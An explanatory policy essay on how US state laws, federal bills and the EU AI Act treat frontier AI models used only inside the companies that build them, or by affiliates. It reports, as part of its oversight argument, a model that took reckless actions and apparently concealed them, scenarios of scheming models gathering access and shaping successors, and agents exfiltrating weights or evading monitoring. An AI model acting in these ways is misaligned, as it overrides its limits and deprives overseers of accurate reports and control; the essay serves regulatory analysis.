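# Internal-use and affiliate exemptions in frontier AI oversight

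## What internal and affiliate use mean, and why oversight can miss them

An internal-use exemption frees a company from a legal duty when it runs an AI model only for its own work. An affiliate exemption frees it when the user is another company in the same corporate group. Lawmakers can write either exemption as an explicit clause or create the same effect through a definition. For example, if a statute's duties apply only to models that a company makes available to "third parties", the statute doesn't cover anything the company does with a model before a third party gets access to it. Lawyers call both kinds of provision carve-outs.

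Exemptions matter most for frontier models, which the US texts define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies that build these models use them for their own coding and research, often well before any customer can use them. A large technology business is also rarely a single legal entity.

### A small corporate group

Suppose a company called Parent owns all the shares of two subsidiaries, Lab and Sister, which are therefore sister companies. Lab trains frontier models, and Sister runs them to sell advertising. Parent's board can direct all three companies, but each is a separate legal person with its own contracts, debts and regulatory duties. A duty on "the developer" therefore applies to Lab, but whether it also applies to Sister depends on the wording.

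Outsiders can also own part of a company in the group. Suppose Lab and an unrelated drug company set up a business to run Lab's models on chemistry, and each owns half the shares. That business is a joint venture. Or suppose Parent sells a fifth of Lab to an investment fund. The fund then has a minority stake, which carries too few votes to run Lab alone, but a contract can give it further rights, such as a veto over the budget or first use of every new model.

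An affiliate of a company is one that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through companies in between. Parent, Lab and Sister are plainly affiliates. The fund probably is not, and the joint venture is a hard case because neither owner can outvote the other, so its status depends on the legal test of control. Real developers also divide roles between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview lists a separate company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, as the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

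### Why duties usually begin at release

Internal use means running a model for the work of the company that built it, without offering it to outsiders. Examples include an engineer having the model write code for the company's servers and a research team leaving a hundred copies running experiments overnight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) calls this "internal deployment" and defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Researchers often use the term, but it doesn't fit well with the California and New York laws, which define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party.

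Most product safety law takes effect when a product reaches a buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys, and clinical trials for medical devices. The customer is most at risk from these products, so a check before sale is early enough. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that AI rules inherited this logic. The drafters of these rules tended to assume that a company develops a system before deploying it, that harm comes from outside use, and that legal duties begin when the system enters the market.

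Lawmakers oversee some other dangerous technologies more closely. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must send regulators their trial protocols before testing starts. California and New York have taken a step toward this kind of oversight by requiring large developers to send a regulator confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

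### How far internal models run ahead

A rule that starts at release misses any earlier use of a model inside the company. In 2026, companies were using models they had not yet released. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, the work of an internal model, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had still not released the model on October 7, when Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reported on the papers. On October 16, a Claude model inside Anthropic found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in less than exponential time, which refuted the long-standing hypothesis that no algorithm could. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core of the method to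 an "internal Claude research model" that worked with no human input.

Those results prove that very capable models were at work behind closed doors. They do not tell anyone how long the models had been there. For that the record is thin:

- OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, as Stix and colleagues found. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and opened it to the public in early 2024.
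- Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026. It published the system card on April 7, 42 days later, and even then offered the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.
- OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Willison (2026) linked to the post on August 1. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, by the account in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so the interval was at least a month.

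The Astra figure is a lower bound, since OpenAI must have been using the model for some time before it had ten results to announce. Taken at face value, these intervals do not show the wait getting longer. But when models improve faster, each month of waiting means a larger gap in capability, so comparing capability may be more informative than counting months. Brinton made such a comparison in *If it's not safe for the public* in November 2026, using a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between late February and late September, the models that most Anthropic employees could use were on average about 5 points ahead of the company's public models on a capability index. This result covers one company and one index, and points do not convert neatly into months, but it is the most direct measurement of the lead so far.

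Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the lead to grow. Releasing a model requires building filters against misuse, securing cloud partners' servers and getting legal approval, none of which advances research. A company racing to build the next model therefore has reason not to release its current one, and more reason if each release provokes public anger about jobs. Stix and colleagues made a related prediction in 2025, that companies would hold back their best systems to keep competitors from learning from them. Sales revenue gives companies a reason to release models, and the leading ones have so far kept doing so. But Patel argues that a company that thinks it can reach superintelligence first will care less and less about this year's sales.

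Safety concerns, as well as racing, can lead companies to hold models back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that many staff at the two companies think their unreleased models may be too dangerous to release. If they are right, a law whose duties begin at release would not cover the most dangerous models, because those models would never be released.

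### What changes when the builder is the user

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Anthropic confirms that it had such a version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards. Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect weaker protection inside companies generally: safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, and failures that customers don't see pose less risk to a company's reputation. They acknowledged in April 2025 that this was speculative, because companies had published almost nothing about their internal practice.

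The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* provides better evidence. It reports that Anthropic's staff had come to use the model broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models. (Affordances are the things a system can reach and act on.) On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes seemed to hide having done so. For the first time, Anthropic had arranged a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, out of concern that the model might damage the company's infrastructure. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for previous models. This doesn't amount to neglect, but it supports the claim that staff give internal models more room.

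Internal use differs from customer use largely in the access it allows. A customer reaches a model through a metered and logged interface. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, and employees who can rewrite the instructions such a system follows. Stix and colleagues go further and imagine a model with permission to alter its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the tools that monitor it. They had no evidence that any company allows this, but argued that nobody outside the company would be in a position to object if it did.

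Companies also use their models to build the next ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a METR study of this at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not have it, and that it let the team bring some plans forward by six months. The post is decent evidence that OpenAI saw the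 lead as valuable, but because an executive wrote it in launch week, it is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

Stix and colleagues build two scenarios on these differences. In one, a company hands much of its research to a model that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The model gathers computing power and access in the course of its ordinary duties and shapes its successors before anyone notices. In the other, which doesn't require scheming, research speeds up so sharply inside one company that a few people accumulate economic and political power before democratic institutions are aware of anything to check. Both scenarios depend on a model good enough to do much of the research, and METR's estimate makes that condition look much closer than it did in April 2025. The Mythos incidents lend less support to the scheming part, because that model overreached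 on a task a user had set, which is worrying but different from pursuing a hidden goal.

### Why a test before release comes too late

METR's January 2025 essay argues that, given these risks, the timing of tests matters. Testing a model before release protects the public from what customers might do with it, but does little about theft, because a thief can use a stolen copy whether or not the company ever releases the original. A test that comes after internal use has begun is too late to stop an employee who has already misused the model in secret. It is also too late to catch an AI agent that sabotages research, or copies its own weights out of the company's control, during training or internal work.

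METR considers tests before release probably necessary but insufficient. It wants companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights, monitor internal use, and disclose how they manage risk from unreleased models. It also asks for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

If lawmakers make a duty start at first internal use instead of at release, it still won't cover a finished model that sits unused on Lab's servers, where a thief can steal it. Only a security duty that begins during training would cover that model.

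Release also gives regulators information that no test can replace. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use generates no such signals, so a regulator depends on what the company decides to disclose.

### Two carve-outs, two repairs

The internal-use problem and the affiliate problem need different fixes, though they are easy to confuse because no outsider gets the model in either case. Suppose a statute requires a safety test before a developer makes a model available to a third party. If Lab has its new model write the code for the next one, the statute requires no test because Lab is using the model internally. Now suppose Lab gives a copy to Sister, which runs it across the advertising business with access to every customer's data. Lab has made the model available to another company,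 but the statute still requires no test if it does not count affiliates as third parties.

Suppose the lawmakers notice Lab's research and require developers to report on their internal use. Lab must now report, but Sister may not have to because it developed nothing, and Lab can fairly answer that Sister's advertising is not Lab's internal use. If the lawmakers instead treat every affiliate as a third party, the rule covers the handover to Sister but nothing Lab does by itself.

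Someone drafting or judging a rule can work through five questions. Their order matters because an exception makes little sense until the drafter has settled the general rule.

1. Which uses does the duty cover? It could begin with training, with any internal use, with use in AI research only, or with release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one, as Patel reports. That would be a duty on one kind of internal use and no other.
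2. Which companies does it bind? Lab is the obvious one. Parent may make the decisions, Sister may run the model, and the joint venture may belong to nobody in particular.
3. Which transfers count as making a model available? Lab could send Sister the weights, or keep them and let Sister's staff log in.
4. Which exceptions should survive? There are real arguments for sparing some internal research, and they bear on how narrow an exception should be and what conditions come with it.
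5. How would anyone know? The public can date the internal use of Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to publish the date. METR had unusual access to the same company, and Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and offers to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes.

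## Reading a US law for what it asks about internal use

A reader can work out what a statute requires for a model used only inside the company by checking each duty separately. Most duties apply when the company takes a particular action, such as when it "deploys", "develops" or "operates" a model. The reader should check how the statute defines that verb, because drafters often give it a narrower meaning than it has in conversation. Assuming the company never releases anything, the reader can then rule out every duty whose triggering action never happens and see which duties remain. Other duties depend on the company's status, for example as a "large frontier developer", and for those the reader should check when the company acquires that status.

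California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good text to practice on because lawmakers in New York and Illinois and the sponsors of a bill in Congress have borrowed its wording. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What SB 53 requires without a release

AGORA, a database of AI laws, contains the full text of the act as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The core of the act is three sections of the Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.11 contains the definitions, 22757.12 the main duties, and 22757.13 the rules on reporting incidents.

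A frontier developer's most visible duty is to publish a transparency report before or while "deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Section 22757.11 defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model. If no third party gets the model, the company has not deployed it and owes no report. The public then does not get the information the report would have contained, which for a large developer includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

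The remaining duties depend on a company's status. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, long before any release, and a large frontier developer when its revenue passes a threshold. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company can't easily argue that the act concerns only models on the market.

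A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Three of the ten subjects the framework must cover bear directly on unreleased models. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) has them in their codified form:

- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
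- how it secures unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms

The act requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework. A developer that doesn't faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can seek. But the act requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject without setting a minimum for the approach, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

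Every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by specifying it in writing, and the office doesn't have to agree. Read literally, "any assessment" covers only assessments that exist, so a company that made none in a quarter has nothing to summarize. The duty to assess comes from the company's own framework, so the company largely decides how much its summaries will contain.

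The duty to report incidents also applies to internal use. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. However, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole Lab's best unreleased model and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if no harm followed.

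Two further protections apply whether or not a model is released. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report such risks to the authorities.

### What the legislature took out in 2025

An earlier version of SB 53, dated July 8, 2025, would have required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they set themselves, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. Developers could have redacted trade secrets and security details if they explained the redactions.

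The September 5 version replaced publication with the confidential summary. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among the amendments that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The same version exempted the summaries from California's public records law because, according to the final act, they may contain information that could threaten public safety. The best argument for replacing publication is that a company may write more frankly to a regulator than to the public. But the July text already protected secrets by allowing redactions, and a summary is much less detailed than an assessment.

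The same round of amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. In July, any unauthorized access to a model's weights counted as an incident, even if no one was hurt.

The September analysis also includes two items on internal use that the July analysis lacks: a review of safeguards before extensive internal use, and an internal-use box on the incident form. The word "extensively" was therefore a late addition. The committee's summary repeats it without explaining it, so neither analysis will help a court work out what the legislature meant by it.

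### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature rewrote its frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same definition of "deploy" as California's law and the same phrase about using a model "extensively internally". A company that releases nothing therefore has much the same obligations in New York as in California: a framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports.

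The differences mostly favor the regulator. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. A company that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the agreement of the responsible office in the Department of Financial Services. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it occurred. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. A company can develop or operate a model without involving a third party, so the filing duty also covers a company that keeps its models internal.

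The act's geographic limit, by contrast, can exclude some internal use. The act covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a lab trains a model in California and only its California staff use it, the act does not cover that model. But if engineers in a Manhattan office log in to the model every day, it is arguably being operated partly in New York.

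New York's law also contains a drafting error. It puts the duty to send internal-use summaries in section 1422, but the clause meant to exempt them from public records requests refers to assessments under section 1421. California's law puts the duty in the section that corresponds to 1421, so New York probably copied the reference without updating it. A judge would likely read the clause as the legislature intended, but a company that relies on confidentiality would want the number corrected.

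Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) dates the signing to July 6, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to July 7. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again defines "deploy" in terms of a third party and leaves "extensively" undefined. It adds a yearly outside audit that also covers the internal-use duties.

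The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Latham & Watkins report, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later. The duty to send internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin with the act. Throughout 2027, a developer would therefore have to send Illinois summaries of "any assessment" of internal use before any Illinois rule required it to plan for one. In practice, companies can fall back on California's framework. A drafter who staggers start dates should check that each duty begins no earlier than the duty it depends on.

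### Two federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Kwon and Casper examine its wording. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, or providing access to it, "outside the custody of the developer". It would forbid deployment by a developer that doesn't comply with a federal evaluation program, so the ban wouldn't apply to a system that stays in the developer's custody. But the bill would also require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. That duty covers anyone who develops such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes an internal research system. The duty to cooperate is therefore broad, but its main sanction is a ban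 on deployment, which would have little effect on a company that doesn't plan to release its system.

The newer bill stays closer to California. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" by a third party too, but changes several of the words around it, and some of the changes are large:

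- The framework must cover how a developer decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. The word "extensively" is gone, so the decision comes at the start of internal use.
- The quarterly summary is of "an assessment" of internal-use risk, where the states have "any assessment". A company can hardly summarize an assessment that it never made, so this wording comes much closer to requiring one.
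- Theft of weights and loss of control are incidents whether or not anyone is hurt, and the company has 72 hours to report them.
- For "very large" developers, a licensed outside body would have to examine risks from internal use as well as from release.

Other changes weaken the bill. It drops the states' requirement that a framework separately address internal-use risk and models that circumvent oversight. Its ban on false statements covers only the transparency report, which a company must produce when it releases a model. A misleading internal-use summary would fall outside that ban, though the general federal law against lying to the government might still apply. California's equivalent ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it.

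The bill also provides for "confidential deployment". A developer that gives a model to a third party under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, may delay publishing the transparency report until it deploys the model without those obligations. In the meantime, it must send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Oddly, this means the Under Secretary gets a full report, including every assessment and its results, when a developer lends a model in confidence to one defense contractor, but only a quarterly summary when the developer gives the model to its entire staff.

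The bill's section on confidential reports mentions "internally deployed models", which contradicts the bill's own definition of deploying as making a model available to a third party. The intended meaning is clear enough, but a company's lawyer could base an argument on the contradiction. The phrase "models in internal use" would have avoided the problem.

As far as the latest reports show, neither bill has displaced the state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared House committees over the summer but none had reached the floor by September 17. Saxena mentions a measure that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Separately, Latham & Watkins note that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

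Federal law could still preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have preempted them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act began as part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

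Federal rules could also replace state duties with the states' permission. All three states let a company follow a designated federal standard in place of some state rules, but they differ in which rules it can replace. In California and New York, the standard can replace incident reporting but not the internal-use summary. Illinois lets a company satisfy the whole act this way, to the extent that the company meets the federal standard. To qualify, the federal standard must require incident reports and audits, but it need not require internal-use summaries. So a federal law that didn't address internal use could, on a generous reading, end the Illinois internal-use duty without preempting state law.

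The table sets the duties in these texts against the two situations. "States" means California, New York and Illinois.

| Duty | Model released to outsiders | Model used only inside the company | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report | Due by the time of release | Not due | FRONTIER Act allows delay for confidential deployments |
| Framework: review before a decision | Covers the decision to deploy | Covers the decision to use the model "extensively internally" | FRONTIER Act covers any internal use; Illinois starts in 2028 |
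| Framework: managing internal-use risk | Applies to the company's own use of the model | Applies | No separate item in the FRONTIER Act |
| Framework: security of unreleased weights | Applies while the weights stay private | Applies | Similar in all four |
| Internal-use summary | Covers the company's own use only | Every three months or on another schedule | California's developers set the schedule alone; elsewhere the regulator must agree |
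| Incident report | Applies | Applies | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere; states require injury for theft or loss of control |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Applies in the states | FRONTIER Act covers only the transparency report |
| Hawley-Blumenthal: handing over code, data and weights on request | Applies | Arguably applies | |
| Hawley-Blumenthal: ban on deploying without compliance | Applies | Doesn't apply | |

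### Testing Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, before Illinois acted and the FRONTIER Act existed, Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and Hawley-Blumenthal texts with the EU's rules. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight: unclear scope, checks that aren't updated as systems change, and regulators who know too little to ask the right questions. The statutory text supports all three findings, though the gaps are not exactly where the paper locates them.

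On scope, their main complaint about the state laws is that "extensively" is undefined, which leaves it unclear when development becomes regulated use. They are right, but the word matters less than they suggest. It appears only once in SB 53's list of duties, in the framework item about reviewing safeguards before a decision. The item on managing internal-use risk doesn't contain it, nor do the summary and incident-report requirements, so a company with modest internal use would still have to meet all three.

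The terms "internal use" and "third party" create more uncertainty about the law's scope than "extensively" does. The definitions in Counsel Stack's copy of section 22757.11, which run from "affiliate" to "property", include neither term. This leaves unclear whether a model is in internal use while it generates training data for its successor and no employee looks at the output. It is also unclear whether contractors with company laptops, or a sister company, are third parties. The answers determine whether a duty covers an activity at all, while the meaning of "extensively" affects only when a review is due.

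Kwon and Casper object that a company decides for itself which changes to a model are big enough to matter. In their example, the company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it daily through February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, but the company owes no disclosure if it has judged each small change immaterial.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company determines when a model is modified enough "to require disclosures pursuant to subdivision (c)". Subdivision (c) covers the transparency report, which is due only on deployment. A company that acknowledged a drastic change to an unreleased model would therefore still owe no extra disclosure. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit because it defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed". The only fixed checkpoint for internal models is the quarterly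 summary.

The lack of information is the most serious gap, and a close reading makes it look worse in California. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data and can't independently check them. They also describe a circular problem, in which a regulator needs to know what a company is running to tell whether the law applies, but can't compel that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York's registration duty partly solves this problem, because the state learns which companies to watch, though not what they are running.

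California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not internal-use summaries. It authorizes the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with other parts of government, but doesn't list the summaries among the documents it may share. It limits access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the act, has no stated right to see them. The office may well read the summaries carefully anyway and find a lawful way to share an alarming one.

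New York does better on sharing. Its office may send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report a developer submits through the confidential channels, which seems to include the summaries, and would let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. Neither fix adds to what the company must write.

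### When does use become "extensive"?

Suppose that Lab, a large frontier developer in California, finishes training a model on January 4 and never offers it to anyone outside the company. Forty engineers use it in the first week, and 400 people use it by the end of the month. On March 1, Lab opens it to all 3,000 staff. Every night, Lab fine-tunes the model on the day's code and corrections.

The first question is whether the model is a frontier model. Computing power used for fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company near the threshold has to keep a running count. If the original training run used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and each night of fine-tuning adds 10^23, the total reaches 10^26 after ten nights and exceeds it on the eleventh. From here on, we assume the original run was well over the threshold.

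Lab owes no transparency report, since it has deployed nothing. It must already have a framework that explains how it reviews its safeguards as part of the decision to use a model extensively. Lab has surely reached that decision by March 1, because opening a model to an entire workforce of 3,000 is extensive use in any ordinary sense, and SB 53 directs courts to construe the law liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Since the review is part of the decision, it should be complete before the 3,000 employees log in. Anthropic, for example, ran a 24-hour alignment review before it used Mythos Preview widely.

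January is harder to judge because the act doesn't define "extensively" by a number of users, hours or computing operations. Kwon and Casper list some possible measures: how long or how much the staff use the model, how deeply the company has built it into its systems, and how far people rely on its output. These can give different dates for when use became extensive. If the first 40 engineers let the model write to production code in week one, it was already deeply integrated even though few people used it. Or suppose Lab gave only 30 researchers access, but they kept thousands of copies running day and night on the design of the next model. A headcount would show almost no use, yet this is the kind of use that worries people most. A reading of "extensively" that missed it would fit badly with an act whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

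On the more sensible reading, whether internal use is extensive depends on how much work the model does and what it can access, as well as who logs in. Lab's use could then have become extensive in the first week. But a company facing a penalty would argue, with some justification, that it had no fair notice of this test.

In practice Lab will decide what counts as extensive use by writing a definition into its framework. A careful company might pick a low threshold, but Lab could write that use becomes extensive when 5,000 employees have access. It would then never reach the threshold, and could skip the review while complying fully with its own framework. The Attorney General's best course would be to argue that the framework was never a "compliant document", because its definition left the statutory word with no effect. No regulator in California has an obvious way to prevent this. The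 state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions every year from 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

Lab fine-tunes the model nightly, making 90 updates between January 4 and April 4. The act requires Lab to repeat the review for an update only if Lab's own framework does. Lab's first summary can cover an assessment of the January model, and the act doesn't plainly require it to mention that its staff now use a version 90 updates later. Leaving that out might make the summary misleading, which the act forbids. Lab must report within 15 days if any version deceives its monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to report the theft of a version if nobody is hurt.

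Under the FRONTIER Act, Lab would need to review its safeguards before the 40 engineers began on January 4, because the bill covers any decision to use a model internally. This would end the dispute over "extensively", but people could still dispute whether an engineer who tries out a partly trained model is already "utilizing" it. The Under Secretary could settle that in the regulations the bill calls for on the minimum content of frameworks.

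A state drafter could replace the adverb with things a company can count. Kwon and Casper weigh two kinds of trigger. A functional trigger depends on how the system is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This is the right thing to regulate, but the regulator has to rely on the company's own account. A mechanical trigger, such as a cap on the total computing power spent running the model, is easier to verify and harder to game, but it may cover harmless use and miss dangerous use. A drafter could combine the two by requiring a review before the model reaches a set number of users, uses a set amount of computing power, or gets permission to change production code or start training runs, whichever comes first. To cover Lab's nightly updates, the rule would need a second trigger for a new review, such as a set amount of further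 training or a new kind of access.

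## Reading the EU AI Act for models that are never released

The European Union's AI Act can be read with the same method as California's SB 53, which is to find the action that triggers each duty and then assume that the company never releases anything. The AI Act is harder to interpret, though. SB 53 refers explicitly to internal use but leaves gaps around it, while the AI Act has no explicit statement on whether internal use is covered. Readers have to infer the answer from general definitions, and lawyers disagree about it.

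The Act regulates both models and systems. The European Commission's working definition of a general-purpose AI model is one trained with more than 10^23 computing operations that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a thousand times lower than the US texts' threshold for a frontier model. An AI system is, roughly, a model plus the parts that let it do something, such as an interface, tools and permissions. The Act's heaviest duties for models apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a general-purpose model big enough to count as a frontier model in the US would normally be in this class.

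### One trigger for models, two for systems

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. This meaning is nearly the reverse of California's "deploy", which requires a third party.

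The Act applies the term "putting into service" to AI systems but not to models. Article 1, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, lists rules on placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose models, it lists only rules on placing them on the market. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, makes the same distinction.

The Act doesn't explain the split, but its definitions suggest a reason. A model counts as general-purpose partly because companies can build it into many different systems, so the drafters seem to have thought of it as a component that one business supplies to others. People use the finished system for some purpose, and the Commission's Blue Guide, its manual on EU product rules, says that a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose.

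The Act's distinction between systems and models matters a great deal for a company that releases nothing. Using a system internally may bring it under the Act, but the system rules in Article 1 are mostly bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules for some others. The company would probably have few obligations under these rules for an internal coding agent. The duties written with frontier models in mind are the model duties, and on a first reading they apply only once a model is placed on the market, so they would not cover a model that is never released.

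### Does own use count?

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the first reading is wrong. Pistillo, who revised the study in May 2026 as a chapter for a legal commentary, treats coverage as an open question but presents an argument for it. Under that argument, a company puts a system into service by letting its staff use it, a model inside that system then counts as placed on the market, and the research exemptions are too narrow to exempt most internal use. Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way but call key boundaries untested.

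This reading starts with the words "for own use". The Act doesn't define "supply", but in other EU product laws the word means making available. The definition of an AI system also doesn't depend on who types the input or reads the output. If Lab, the developer in the earlier examples, gives its engineers in Dublin access to a coding agent, it has made a system available for its own use in the Union.

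One possible objection, that supply takes two parties, is weak because it would leave the words "for own use" with almost no effect. A slightly better objection rests on "intended purpose", which the Act defines by reference to a provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An internal tool may have none of these. Pistillo replies that if a provider intended internal use, internal use is the purpose.

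The words "in the Union" are a more serious limit. If Lab runs its agent in California for Californian staff, it is hard to call that "own use in the Union". Two other parts of Article 2 cover some of these cases. One covers deployers located in the Union wherever the developer built the system, so it could apply if engineers in Dublin log in to a Californian server. The other covers foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the Union. Pistillo's example is a lab that runs an internal research system overseas and sends the results to its European staff. But a lab with no European staff, whose internal results never leave the US, would fall outside all three provisions. New York's law has a similar geographic gap.

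### How Recital 97 gets from systems to models

Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law. Recital 97 says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system, and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo uses this recital to extend the argument from systems to models. Bare weights can't read a codebase or launch a training run, so companies nearly always use their models inside systems. On this reading, the first internal use of such a system would also place the model on the market, and the Act's duties for models would apply.

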